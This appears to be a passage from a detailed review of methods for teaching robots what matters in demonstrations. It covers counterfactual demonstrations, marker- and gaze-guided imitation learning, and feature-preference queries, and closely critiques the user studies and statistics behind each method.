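In the three settings Peng and colleagues used, a simulator could supply the edited scenes. In a home, a program would have to edit photographs, and image editors are now good enough to make this plausible. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edited a robot's camera images to show, for example, a blue table or a person standing nearby, and used only these images to predict how often two policies would succeed in twelve changed conditions. In more than 500 trials on a physical robot, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

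The edits had faults that matter for DFA. Changing the lighting left the old shadows in place, and an added object's geometry could be inconsistent between the overhead and wrist cameras. The test was also easier than DFA's, because Majumdar and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the first image of a run was to the policy and did not check what the policy would do next.

DFA has to run the policy after the edit, so it needs every later image too. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, generated them with a video model. One program edits the overhead image, another fills in the views from the other cameras, and the video model then predicts what each camera will see as the robot moves. The team compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For one policy, the simulator correctly predicted that performance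 would drop least with added distractors, more with a new background, and most with an unfamiliar object to handle. Many of the failures with unfamiliar objects probably happened because the policy approached a familiar object instead. In the videos, for instance, it approached a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

However, success rates in the simulator were lower than on the real robot. This gap matters less for ranking conditions than it would for DFA, which depends on individual runs. If the policy failed to lift a ceramic mug in the video but could have lifted it in reality, the program would discard the right edit and either show the owner a worse explanation or find none.

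### When a yes or no is too coarse

Several edits may explain a failure equally well. If the factory's mugs were all white ceramic and the owner's is blue glass, the policy might succeed when the program changes either the material or the colour. Each edit changes one concept, so they score equally on the objective. Peng and colleagues recognise that there may be no unique answer, and have the user check the proposed concept after watching both runs. But she can judge only the concept she is shown. If she sees the white glass mug and approves colour as irrelevant, the new copies vary the colour of a glass mug and the robot learns nothing about other materials. Showing her every tied edit would let her judge both concepts after one demonstration.

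Her answer may also be more specific than DFA allows. DFA lets her mark a concept as irrelevant for one value or for all values, but not for a chosen group, such as blue and green but not red. Suppose the first owner will accept any mug except the red one, which belongs to her flatmate. If she approves all 81 colours, one of the copies will show the robot taking the flatmate's mug. If she approves them one at a time, she has to approve dozens. The algorithm could handle this, since it makes the copies one value at a time and could skip red, but DFA gives her no convenient way to select a group. Peng and colleagues leave better interfaces for future work.

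A concept may also matter only in some circumstances. A mug's colour could be irrelevant on an ordinary morning but important when guests are using the white mugs. If the user answers only once, after one failure, the robot can't know when that answer stops applying.

### Copying the grip along with the choice

Even if the user's answer is right, her actions may be wrong for the altered object. Peng and colleagues justify reusing actions in the mug example by assuming the glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones. This assumption ignores weight, friction and how easily the mug breaks. Suppose the first owner grips the glass mug with 5 newtons to avoid cracking it, while her heavy ceramic mug slips out of any grip below 8 newtons. The copies would pair pictures of the ceramic mug with the 5-newton grip, so the robot could start dropping a mug it used to carry safely.

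*GenAug* (Chen, Kiami and colleagues, 2023), a method for altering training images without asking a user, reduces this risk through its choice of robot and edits. It changes an object's material to glass, marble or wood and keeps the recorded action. The robot lifts objects from above with a suction cup, so the movement depends mainly on where the cup touches. A robot with fingers can go wrong in more ways. When the method changes only an object's appearance, it keeps the object's outline and position fixed. It also removes any added distractor that overlaps the object or its destination.

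Changes of shape are riskier. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found, in simulation, small changes to an object's geometry that made a policy fail badly at grasping, inserting parts or opening drawers. Tests on physical robots confirmed the problem for grasping and insertion. Those policies could at least respond to information about the objects, whereas the actions in a copied demonstration are fixed. Approving all 29 shapes in a real kitchen would therefore produce many copies with useless grasps.

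Part of the trouble is that "Should the material matter?" can mean "Would you want a different object if the material changed?" or "Should the robot hold it differently?" The first owner would answer no to the first question and perhaps yes to the second. If she would answer yes to the second, material is relevant under the definition DFA needs, because changing it should change the robot's actions. But she may well answer the first question, since the robot's mistake was about which mug she wanted. The program could ask both questions, or try each copied action in a physics simulator before adding it to the training data.

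### Training a policy without a written reward

Peng and colleagues write R′ for the reward the user has in mind, but DFA never estimates it. The user's judgement that a run failed, her demonstration and her answer about the concept all depend on R′. DFA turns them into image-action pairs, and the policy learns from these by imitation.

With an explicit reward, the first owner's answer would set the weight on "glass" to zero, and another robot could reuse that weight. After DFA, the answer is reflected only in how the policy responds to pictures of mugs. If the owner buys a new robot whose hand can't reproduce her demonstrated movements, the program has to collect a new demonstration. It also has to ask her about the glass again, unless it kept a separate record of her answer.

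## Experiments with people who saw counterfactual demonstrations

DFA works only if people can judge concepts correctly. Peng and colleagues tested whether they can in a pilot with five people and a main study with 20. Participants watched a simulated robot fail and tried to name the concept that caused the failure. They also said whether that concept should matter, given an aim the researchers had assigned.

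### Three simulated tasks and five kinds of change

| Environment | Task | Objects | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Move to a coloured goal within 20 steps | Goal, distractor | 4 colours |
| Minigrid | Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps | Key, door, goal, distractor | 4 colours |
| VIMA | Put one object on another | Object, goal, up to two distractors | 81 colours, 29 shapes |

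The policies learned from a narrow set of demonstrations. In 2D navigation, the policy learned from 10 demonstrations in which the agent always started at the top left and the goal, in one randomly chosen colour, was always at the bottom right, with nothing else in view.

The researchers then changed the scene in one of three ways, so they knew the cause of each failure. The assigned aim decided whether the first two changes were relevant, which makes five kinds of shift in all:

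| Change | Aim that makes it irrelevant | Aim that makes it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The goal has a new colour | "go to any goal" | "go to the yellow goal" |
| A distractor appears | "ignore the distractor" | "ignore the red distractor" |
| Something else, such as a goal in a new place | None | Always relevant |

When the goal had moved, the right answer was that none of the listed concepts had caused the failure, because the list did not include location.

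### The pilot

The five people in the pilot worked on VIMA without any counterfactuals. Each received five random tasks and had to select the concepts that mattered. None did better than chance.

When the researchers talked to them afterwards, two said they had selected too many concepts because they weren't sure how the concepts would affect the robot. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the two shapes matter, but these participants also selected the two colours. The other three selected too few. For "put it on the blue pan", they selected the goal's colour but not its shape, since it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything but a pan.

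In DFA, marking too few concepts as relevant would do more harm than marking too many. A user who wrongly marks shape as irrelevant teaches the robot to put things on objects that aren't pans, whereas wrongly marking colour as relevant only means the robot doesn't get copies of the demonstration in other colours.

The pilot is weak evidence that people are no better than chance. Two objects with two concepts each give 16 possible selections, including the empty one. Someone choosing at random would get at least one of five tasks right 28% of the time, so a participant would have needed two correct answers to do clearly better than chance. Pilot participants were also asked which concepts were relevant to an aim, whereas participants in the main study were asked which concept had caused a failure, and people could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

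Peng told MIT that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". In the pilot, three of the five people did not imagine the alternative for themselves, which suggests that people are good at this mainly when someone shows it to them.

### Naming the concept behind a failure

The 20 participants in the main study were aged 18 to 35 and took part in person at MIT. Only 10% had worked with machine learning. The researchers first explained each environment, its list of concepts and what a counterfactual demonstration is, and showed an example of each type of change. Every participant then did 12 tasks: three in 2D navigation, three in Minigrid and six in VIMA. That gave 240 responses in total.

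In the baseline condition, participants saw only the failed run. They named the concepts they thought had caused the failure, then said whether those concepts should matter for the assigned goal. In the other condition, participants also saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered the same questions.

Participants identified the changed concept significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than without (p < 0.001, chi-squared test). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which Peng and colleagues expected because the domain has by far the most concepts. A VIMA scene can contain eight combinations of object and concept, compared with two in 2D navigation, so an unaided guess is more likely to be wrong.

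The result is convincing but not very surprising. The two clips differ in the concept that the program changed, so a participant who had seen both only had to spot the difference. Since DFA's program made the change, it could also describe it to the user in a sentence. A control group given this sentence instead of the second clip would have shown whether watching the robot succeed adds anything.

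The scoring rule was also lenient. An answer about a changed object counted as correct if it included the right object and concept, and participants could name several. Someone who selected everything on the list would have been right about every changed object, even though the pilot treated such answers as mistakes. This leniency probably raised baseline scores more, since people who are unsure have more reason to select everything. If so, the true benefit of counterfactuals is larger than measured.

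### Whether answers followed the aim

Correctly naming the cause of a failure shows only that a person understands the robot. To test whether participants' answers also reflected what they wanted, Peng and colleagues used the tasks where the aim made the changed concept relevant. For example, if the aim is to go to the blue object and the counterfactual shows that the robot would have succeeded if the object had been red, the participant should reject the change because the object needs to be blue. Participants rejected such changes 79% of the time.

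That percentage alone could be misleading, because someone who rejected every change would score 100%. Better evidence comes from matching tasks where the concept was irrelevant, which participants answered differently (p < 0.001, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). When a goal changes colour, the failure and the counterfactual can be the same under either aim, so the aim can explain the different answers but the robot's behaviour can't. This result is therefore evidence about the user's reward and not just the policy. The distractor tasks are less clear. In 2D navigation, only the relevant distractors stood in the robot's way, so participants may have been responding to the obstacle instead of the aim.

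In the other 21% of cases, participants accepted a change they should have rejected. If the robot were trained on their answers, the program would make copies of the demonstration with the blue object changed to red, green and yellow, and three of the four training examples would teach the robot to ignore colour. In VIMA, 80 of the 81 examples would do so. The robot might still reach a blue object that was on its own, but its training would not lead it to choose that object over a red one beside it.

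How often this would happen in a home depends on how often the proposed concept is relevant. The researchers made it relevant in half of these tasks. Suppose users correctly agree to ignore 90% of irrelevant concepts (the paper doesn't report this figure). With the study's even split, 19% of the concepts that users told the robot to ignore would matter to them. If only one proposed concept in ten were relevant, that share would fall to 2.5%.

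### What the fine-tuning comparison measured

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned policies on altered copies of a demonstration, using only tasks where the changed concept was irrelevant. They tested each policy on 10 new tasks that fitted the same aim. The conditions differed in which concept the copies varied:

| Condition | Concept varied in the copies |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | Random |
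| Users without counterfactuals | The right one as often as these users had named it, otherwise random |
| Users with counterfactuals | The right one as often as these users had named it, otherwise random |
| Perfect feedback | Always the right one |

More accurate feedback improved policies more efficiently, so feedback from users who saw counterfactual demonstrations worked better than feedback from users who did not. Perfect feedback gave an upper limit on what any user could have achieved.

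No policy trained on the answers that a particular person gave in a session. The researchers took the share of correct answers in each environment and varied the right concept at that rate. If q is this share, C the success rate after varying the right concept and N the success rate after varying a random one, then the average is roughly

success = qC + (1 − q)N

For example, let C be 90% and N be 50%. Users who name the right concept 40% of the time would get a success rate of 66%, and users who name it 80% of the time would get 82%. The first experiment had already shown that counterfactuals raise q, so the users who saw them were bound to get a higher success rate if C is larger than N. The fine-tuning in effect tested that condition, which is whether varying the right concept helps more than varying a random one. This is useful to know, particularly in VIMA, where random copies will often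 vary something unrelated to the failure.

The averages also don't show the effects of two kinds of human error. The first is systematic mistakes. The three people in the pilot who selected too few concepts all made the same sort of mistake, and a user who repeats one could push the policy steadily in the wrong direction. The second is wrong approvals. The comparison assumed that users who had named an irrelevant concept would agree that it was irrelevant. It left out the tasks where the concept was relevant, so nobody measured how much damage the 21% of wrong approvals would do.

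MIT reported that the method took less of a person's time. The experiments do not establish this directly, because the paper reports no timings and participants gave no demonstrations. The method would save time by requiring fewer demonstrations, but the time users spend watching clips and answering questions would reduce that saving.

### Separate groups, or the same people twice?

The paper calls the study "between-subject", which would mean that some participants saw counterfactuals and others did not. Its results section also refers to a baseline group and an experimental group. But in the procedure it describes, participants saw the failed run and answered the questions, then "next" saw a counterfactual and repeated the process. Read literally, this means every participant answered the questions for each task twice.

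The 240 responses from 20 people with 12 tasks each could mean that everyone answered once per task, or that everyone gave two answers per task and the researchers counted each pair as one response.

The 79% figure weakly suggests that the same people answered twice. Of the 240 responses, 160 concerned a changed object or a distractor, and the concept was relevant in half of those, or 80. If all 20 participants saw counterfactuals, 63 rejections out of 80 would round to 79%. If only 10 did, there would be 40 such responses, and no whole number out of 40 rounds to 79% (31 gives 78% and 32 gives 80%). However, the groups may have been unequal, and the paper's percentages are not always exact. For instance, the paper reports that 24% of participants had a technical background, which is impossible with 20 people.

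If participants did answer twice, the counterfactual always came second. Some may have corrected their first answer just because they had more time to think, or because being asked again suggested that they had been wrong, which would exaggerate the counterfactual's benefit. For example, if half the first answers were wrong and a second look alone fixed a fifth of those, accuracy would rise from 50% to 60% without any help from the counterfactual. The measured benefit could also be too small, because after a few counterfactuals participants would have a better idea of what makes these robots fail, and their first answers on later tasks would improve. The researchers could have separated these effects by showing some participants the failed run a second time instead of a counterfactual.

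If the groups were separate, order would not matter, but each group would have had only about 10 people. The two participants who had worked with machine learning could have been in the same group and raised its accuracy.

The difference in accuracy implied by the p-value also depends on the design. If the researchers tested each environment separately and split participants into two equal groups, 2D navigation and Minigrid would each have 30 answers per condition, and p < 0.001 would require a difference of at least 33 percentage points. If the same 20 people answered under both conditions, there would be 60 answers per condition, and 17 points could be enough. An ordinary chi-squared test also treats every answer as independent, although each participant gave several. Correcting for this is unlikely to overturn the result. With separate groups and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's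 answers, a p-value of 0.001 in VIMA would become about 0.04.

### Perfect demonstrations and borrowed aims

In the study, an oracle (a demonstrator that always acts correctly) supplied the demonstrations that a user would give in a home. This difference could be considerable because DFA matches actions step by step. If each of a person's actions independently has a 99% chance of being close enough to the policy's, all 20 steps in 2D navigation will match 82% of the time, and all 35 steps in Minigrid will match 70% of the time. At 95% per step, these figures fall to 36% and 17%. The effect would be smaller in VIMA because each action there is a complete pick-and-place movement.

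Because the experiment used an oracle, it also didn't test whether people notice a bad explanation. A clumsy demonstration could lead the program to propose the wrong concept. Participants who trusted every clip would have done well in this study, but they would pass on the program's mistakes when using it in a home.

The 79% is hard to apply to real owners because participants were assigned their aims. A participant told to "put the green object on the goal" can tell from the word "green" that colour matters. The paper takes its result as confirmation that people have preferences which the task definition may leave out, but the researchers had written the preference into the task. An owner who says "get my mug" has to realise for herself that the material matters to her. But she also knows her own wishes better than a participant knows a researcher's sentence, and she may be less likely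 to make a careless mistake about her own kitchen. The study can't show which effect is larger.

Participants also knew the list of possible concepts and had seen an example of each type of change before they started. An owner at home would have neither advantage. This probably matters most in the unaided condition, where she would have to think of the mug's material without a list to remind her. An owner who sees the counterfactual can see the concept in the clip, so counterfactuals could help more in a home than they did in the study, as long as the program finds the right edit.

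*Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023), a thesis completed a few months before the paper, also reports that DFA helped people diagnose failures more accurately than watching the robot alone. It is not an independent replication, because it describes the same framework from the same laboratory. MIT reported that the researchers hoped to move from simulation to real robots. With real robots, the mug, lighting and shelf may all change at once, and a counterfactual that changes only the mug may no longer be enough to turn the failure into a success.

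## Studies in which teachers mark, describe or look at what matters

In DFA, teachers answer questions about a concept only after the robot has failed. Teachers can also indicate what matters earlier, while demonstrating the task, by attaching a marker to an object, describing what they are doing, or letting an eye tracker record where they look.

In their analysis of linear policies, Dai and colleagues use the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee when the cup always stands beside a bowl. They designed CIVIL so that the teacher can tell the robot which of the two objects matters while teaching it.

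### How CIVIL uses marks and words

Before the first demonstration, the teacher sticks small cubes on the objects that matter, here the cup and the coffee machine. The cubes are two centimetres wide and carry printed patterns so that a camera can track their position and orientation. While she steers the arm, she also says what she is doing, such as "pick up the cup". The robot records its camera images y, its joint state x, her actions u, the cubes' poses b and her words.

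Afterwards the teacher removes the markers, and a program paints them out of the recorded images so that the policy cannot learn to depend on them. Another program finds the objects she mentioned or marked, draws a box around each, and sets every pixel outside the boxes to zero. The resulting image y′ shows the cup and the coffee machine but not the bowl, unless the bowl overlaps one of the boxes.

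A network f then compresses y′ into a short list of features. One part, the explicit features, has to match the marker poses. The other part, the implicit features, can hold anything else inside the boxes that helps predict the teacher's actions, such as whether a light on the coffee machine is on. The network and the policy train together to minimise

−log P(u | x, f(x, y′)) − log P(b | explicit part of f(x, y′))

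The first term is ordinary imitation, and the second penalises features that get the marked positions wrong.

In use, the robot has no markers or descriptions, so it cannot produce y′. A second training phase therefore freezes f and the policy, and trains a new network c to get the same features from the full image:

Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

The robot then runs c on ordinary camera images and passes the result to the policy.

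Because c receives the full image, it can still rely on the bowl instead of the cup. If the bowl always stands 10 centimetres to the left of the cup, c could locate the bowl, add 10 centimetres and match the features of f perfectly. Dai and colleagues have an optional step that would prevent this. They record extra scenes, called play data, with markers and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. If the teacher moves the bowl around while the marker stays on the cup, c can no longer use the bowl to locate the cup. This step seems more necessary than "optional" suggests when a cue never varies in the demonstrations.

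### Simulations and tests on a Franka arm

Dai and colleagues first tested CIVIL in CALVIN, a simulator with a robot arm, coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb. They compared it with behaviour cloning and four other methods. BYOL gets its features from randomly altered images, VIOLA from five random objects that always included the relevant one, Task-VIOLA from objects a teacher selects, and CLIP from a pretrained vision-language network. They trained each method ten times on each amount of data, up to 120 demonstrations, and tested every policy on 100 random arrangements. The simulator supplied perfect object bounding boxes and positions.

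In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

However, CIVIL's training data probably included some examples from the middle, because it also trained on as many play scenes as demonstrations, with the objects in random positions and the block's position recorded. Dai and colleagues describe only one other method, BYOL, as using these scenes, and it received only the images. Some of CIVIL's lead may therefore come from the extra labelled scenes and not from information about which object mattered.

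In another task, the robot had to open the drawer if the bulb was on and move the door if it was off. There was no play data, and plain behaviour cloning did surprisingly well. Dai and colleagues report that CIVIL was significantly better than four of the five other methods, but they give no such result for behaviour cloning. In a stacking task that combined the bulb with moving blocks, CIVIL was significantly better than all five.

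In the tests on a physical Franka arm, irrelevant objects were deliberately placed in the training scenes as misleading cues. In one task, the robot had to stir the contents of a pan if they were vegetables and scoop them if they were meat. During training, a tomato can was always in view with the vegetables and a sauce bottle with the meat. In another task, the cup that the robot had to pick up always had a bowl in front of it during training. An expert gave 10 demonstrations of pressing a button and 20 of each other task. The irrelevant objects were then moved to random places for testing.

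CIVIL had the highest success rate in all four tasks and did particularly well when the target was somewhere new. FiLM, which uses the teacher's words to adjust visual features, came second. Task-VIOLA succeeded less than 15% of the time in every task, partly because it had to find the objects while the robot was moving and often lost them when the gripper touched them. These tests did not include behaviour cloning, so they do not isolate what the marks and words contributed.

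### Five minutes of teaching

The user study compared CIVIL with behaviour cloning under equal teaching time. Ten students taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They had five minutes each time, including time spent placing markers and collecting play data. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the extra inputs and about 11 without.

Dai and colleagues pooled the data from all participants, so no robot learned from one person alone. They drew 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for behaviour cloning, about seven minutes of teaching for each method, and repeated the training three times. They tested both methods in nine arrangements, three of which put the coffee machine in a new position. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for behaviour cloning.

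Much of that gap came from failures to pick up the cup, before the robot reached the coffee machine. The cup always started in the same place, yet the behaviour-cloning policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. If the behaviour-cloning policy had picked up the cup as often as CIVIL and then delivered it at its own usual rate, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time. The random clutter on the table may have interfered with its grasp, but Dai and colleagues also suggest that marker readings make a policy more precise, which would help even on an empty table.

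Participants rated the markers and speech significantly above neutral for intuitiveness. The survey asked only about these, so it does not establish the hypothesis that the method would be as intuitive as plain demonstration. Eight of the ten participants had also worked with robots before.

Marking an object takes little time. In *RECON* (Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of CIVIL from the same laboratory, an expert attached a radio beacon to a plate and taught a robot to put toast on it, with a bowl elsewhere on the table. Attaching the beacon took 2.3 seconds, and a demonstration took 16.6 seconds. Four demonstrations with the beacon took 75 seconds, including four seconds of moving the bowl around for play data. Without the beacon, the robot needed more than six demonstrations, or more than 99 seconds, to do about as well.

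### Steering a network with the teacher's gaze

Recording people's gaze takes even less effort from them, because they look at things while they work anyway. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded people's gaze as they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. Each point a player looked at becomes a bright spot on a map of the image. The map for each frame also includes glances from nearby frames, as fainter and wider spots. In the Atari games, a glance two frames away had a weight of 0.7² = 0.49. Later glances are included as well as earlier ones, because people tend to look at things shortly before they become important.

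The policy then learns by minimising

imitation error + λ × average of (A − g)²

where g is the gaze map and A is a map of how strongly the network's last image layer responds to each part of the picture. The second term raises the response where the person looked and lowers it elsewhere. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that misleading cues cannot affect a policy if the cues do not affect the expert's gaze and the gaze map determines all of the policy's visual features. But a policy that met the second condition would be of little use. A driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so her gaze alone does not show whether the car should stop. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recognise that useful features must contain more than the gaze map, so the guarantee does not cover the method they use. They also acknowledge that experts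 sometimes look at misleading cues.

The misleading version of the Atari games displayed the previous action on the screen, as in the work of de Haan and colleagues. The table shows how much each method improved on behaviour cloning, averaged over the 15 games. GRIL predicts the player's gaze along with the action, GMD uses gaze to choose which parts of the network to switch off, and OREO hides whole objects at random without using gaze.

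| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |

GABRIL helped more when the cue was present, as expected if gaze draws the network away from the cue, but most of the damage remained. On average across the games, the displayed action cut behaviour cloning's scores by about 30% and GABRIL's by about 22%. In DemonAttack, GABRIL's score fell from 1,123 to 437. A likely reason is that the gaze term weakens the network's response to the corner of the screen without removing it, and a weak response may be enough to convey a single number.

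In CARLA, GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting, more than any other method tested. Each figure comes from one trained policy. GABRIL is not designed for cues from the sequence of events, such as when a car stays stopped because it was stopped a moment ago.

### Gaze recorded through the robot's own cameras

The largest test on a physical robot is more recent. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, had 20 people operate a robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker. They collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. In training, they penalised the difference between the gaze map G and the policy's attention S, a set of weights over patches of the image that add up to 1:

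λ Σ G log(G / S)

Suppose the operator's gaze is 80% on a cup and 20% on a plate, while the policy gives 40% of its attention to the cup, 20% to the plate and 40% to the background. The sum is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 1, or about 0.55. It falls to zero if the policy moves the background's 40% to the cup.

Across 18 tasks with 100 trials each, using gaze raised the success rate of π0.5 from 48.1% to 58.6%. Half the trials used the usual scene, and the other half used altered scenes, with objects moved, their appearance changed or distractors added. Success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in the usual scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in the altered ones. With or without gaze, success was about 16 percentage points lower in the altered scenes, so these results do not show that gaze made the policy less dependent on incidental features of the scene.

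In six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied the attention target and the strength of the penalty:

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze, ten times the penalty | 58.0% |
| Gaze predicted by a network | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All parts equally | 49.5% |

The method is sensitive to the size of the penalty, so choosing the best setting on these tasks could have exaggerated the benefit. On the other 12 tasks, the same setting still improved success by almost 9 points.

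Predicted gaze provided more than half the benefit of recorded gaze. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026), predicted gaze alone raised success on a set of LIBERO tasks from 85.9% to 95.5%. It needs no eye tracker, but a prediction of where people generally look cannot show what a particular user wants, because the same video would produce the same map for both owners of the glass mug.

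Gaze can also control how much detail a robot receives. The system in *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) processes the area around the gaze point in fine detail and the rest coarsely. This reduced computation and made policies more robust to background distractors.

### What a mark, a glance and a sentence can express

A teacher's gaze can help show which of two objects a demonstration refers to. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) asked people to place a ladle either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. Both instructions led to the same spot, in the gap between the plate and the bowl. On average, people looked longer at whichever of the two objects their instruction named.

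Saran and colleagues then added gaze to Bayesian IRL, which estimates how probable each possible reward is. Their method penalises any reward that gives more weight to the object the person looked at less, and the penalty is the ratio of the viewing times. If someone looks at the plate for six seconds and the bowl for two, a reward centred on the bowl gets a penalty of 3 and one centred on the plate gets none. With five video demonstrations, adding gaze reduced the average loss from choosing a poor position by 67%. Unlike GABRIL, the method uses gaze to choose between explicit rewards, though only for one simple placement task.

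Marking or looking at an object doesn't show which of its features matters. If the red mug is on the right, a teacher who wants the red mug and a teacher who wants the right-hand mug would both mark it and look at it. *Task-specific modulation of memory for object features in natural scenes* describes earlier eye-tracking experiments which suggest that people take in just one aspect of an object, such as its colour or location, in a single fixation. An eye tracker records where they looked but not which aspect they took in.

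| What the teacher means | Mark | Glance | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup matters and the bowl does not | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| The red mug, wherever it stands | No | No | Yes |
| The mug's position matters and its colour does not | No | No | Yes |
| Grip the cup at exactly this point | Yes | Roughly | With difficulty |

Varied demonstrations can supply some of the information that a mark leaves out. In one of the simulations by Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, the robot had to reach the middle one of three objects, whose order changed each time. The beacon was always on the middle object, so it moved from one object to another. Together, the demonstrations showed that being in the middle mattered, which no single beacon reading did.

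CIVIL accepts sentences but uses them only to find objects. If the first owner of the glass mug said "get my mug, whatever it's made of", the program would draw a box around the mug and ignore the rest of the sentence. The glass would still be visible inside the box, so the implicit features could depend on it. The explicit features leave out colour and material only because the designers chose markers that measure position and orientation. To use the whole sentence, CIVIL would need something like the relevance masks that language models produce.

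### When people look at the wrong things or forget to mark the right ones

People doing familiar tasks mostly look at what they need. *The Statistics of Eye Movements and Binocular Disparities during VR Gaming* summarises a classic study of people making tea, in which nearly all fixations were on objects the person was handling or about to handle. Saran and colleagues likewise found that people teaching a robot rarely looked at irrelevant objects, whether they did the task by hand or moved the robot's arm.

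The teachers' gaze was harder to interpret when they moved the robot's arm, because they kept glancing at the gripper. In a pouring task, they made 12 times as many gaze switches between objects as when they poured by hand, partly because the recordings were much longer. On average, novices looked at the gripper more than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gaze is also less selective when people are busy or the scene is cluttered. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, people making tea and sandwiches spent more time looking at irrelevant objects when under high mental load. Steering an unfamiliar robot could have the same effect. In *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search*, young adults looked at irrelevant objects 9.1 times on average in the simplest virtual scenes and 19.0 times in the most cluttered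 ones. For older adults, the figures were 12.1 and 30.2. These participants were searching, which involves looking at objects to rule them out, as the second owner of the glass mug would do before leaving it on the shelf.

GABRIL's gaze data came from more favourable conditions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told players to look only at the screen and discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or performed poorly.

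There is less evidence about how often teachers forget to mark an object. Dai and colleagues warn that teachers could forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, but they do not report how often their participants did so. The task had only two essential objects, and they had explained beforehand that markers belong on objects of interest. Omissions may be common in a home. In the DFA pilot, three of five people left out concepts that mattered even with a list in front of them.

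Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues simulated mistakes in marking, using a task where the robot had to move away from a red object. A beacon on a neighbouring object, or one that reported only one of the red object's two coordinates, was worse than a correct beacon but better than none. Only a beacon on a random object in each demonstration did worse than no beacon. Marking the neighbouring object was a mild mistake, though, because all the objects moved in a circle and its position probably helped to predict where the red one was.

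A teacher's mistakes are likely to do more harm in CIVIL than in the earlier method. A misplaced beacon in the earlier method guides the network poorly but leaves the image intact, whereas CIVIL blacks out whatever the teacher fails to mark or mention. If she forgets the coffee machine, the policy trains on images without it and can't learn to adjust when the machine is moved, however many demonstrations she gives. Dai and colleagues suggest that the robot could remind her during the demonstrations.

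## User studies of feature explanations and typed corrections

A robot must be able to tell what a teacher left out before it can remind her of it. One option is to have her explain her choices as she makes them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) show a person two examples and ask which she prefers, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered to her choice. They treat every feature she leaves out as irrelevant to that choice.

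Suppose the user of the red mug compares a clip of the robot taking the red mug from the right with one of it taking the blue mug from the left. She picks the first and says the colour mattered. The program then swaps the sides, which she didn't mention, and keeps her answer, so the red mug on the left also beats the blue mug on the right. The first comparison depends on w₁ + w₂ and the second on w₁ − w₂, so the extra comparison is as informative as a demonstration with the mugs swapped, and nobody has to rearrange them.

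The number of extra comparisons grows quickly with the number of features the user doesn't mention. If two examples differ in six features and she mentions one, the other five can be swapped in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. All 31 comparisons assume that she left those five features out because they didn't matter. If she forgot one that did, as people did in the DFA pilot, 16 of the comparisons would swap it and might carry the wrong label. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only the values in the pair she saw, without assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

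The method was tested on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. In simulation, it needed fewer examples than learning from ordinary comparisons, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

In a study with 36 people, each group of 12 answered 30 questions of one kind. The first group only chose between mushrooms. The second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the third added a written description of what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, again most clearly when few features mattered. The second group took longer and reported more frustration than the first, but the third did not differ significantly from the first on either measure. This is odd because the third group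 apparently did everything the second did and also wrote descriptions. Each group had 12 different people, so chance differences between the groups may explain the result, and the study is weak evidence that writing descriptions adds no time or frustration.

The researchers also gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore shows that people can report which features they used in a calculation, which may be easier than explaining their own tastes. Hwang and colleagues add that this method needs a structured list of features and was tested only in limited settings, which is why their own method accepts reasons in free text.

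### How a robot can find a neglected feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot looks for gaps in its existing demonstrations. If someone carries a cup across a table ten times and keeps it upright every time, she was probably attending to its angle. If her distance from a laptop ranges from 5 to 60 centimetres, the robot can't tell whether she was indifferent to the laptop or not attending to it, so it asks for more demonstrations.

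ASQ first calculates how much each feature varies across the n demonstrations:

σᵢ² = Σ (φᵢ(τ) − average of φᵢ)² / (n − 1)

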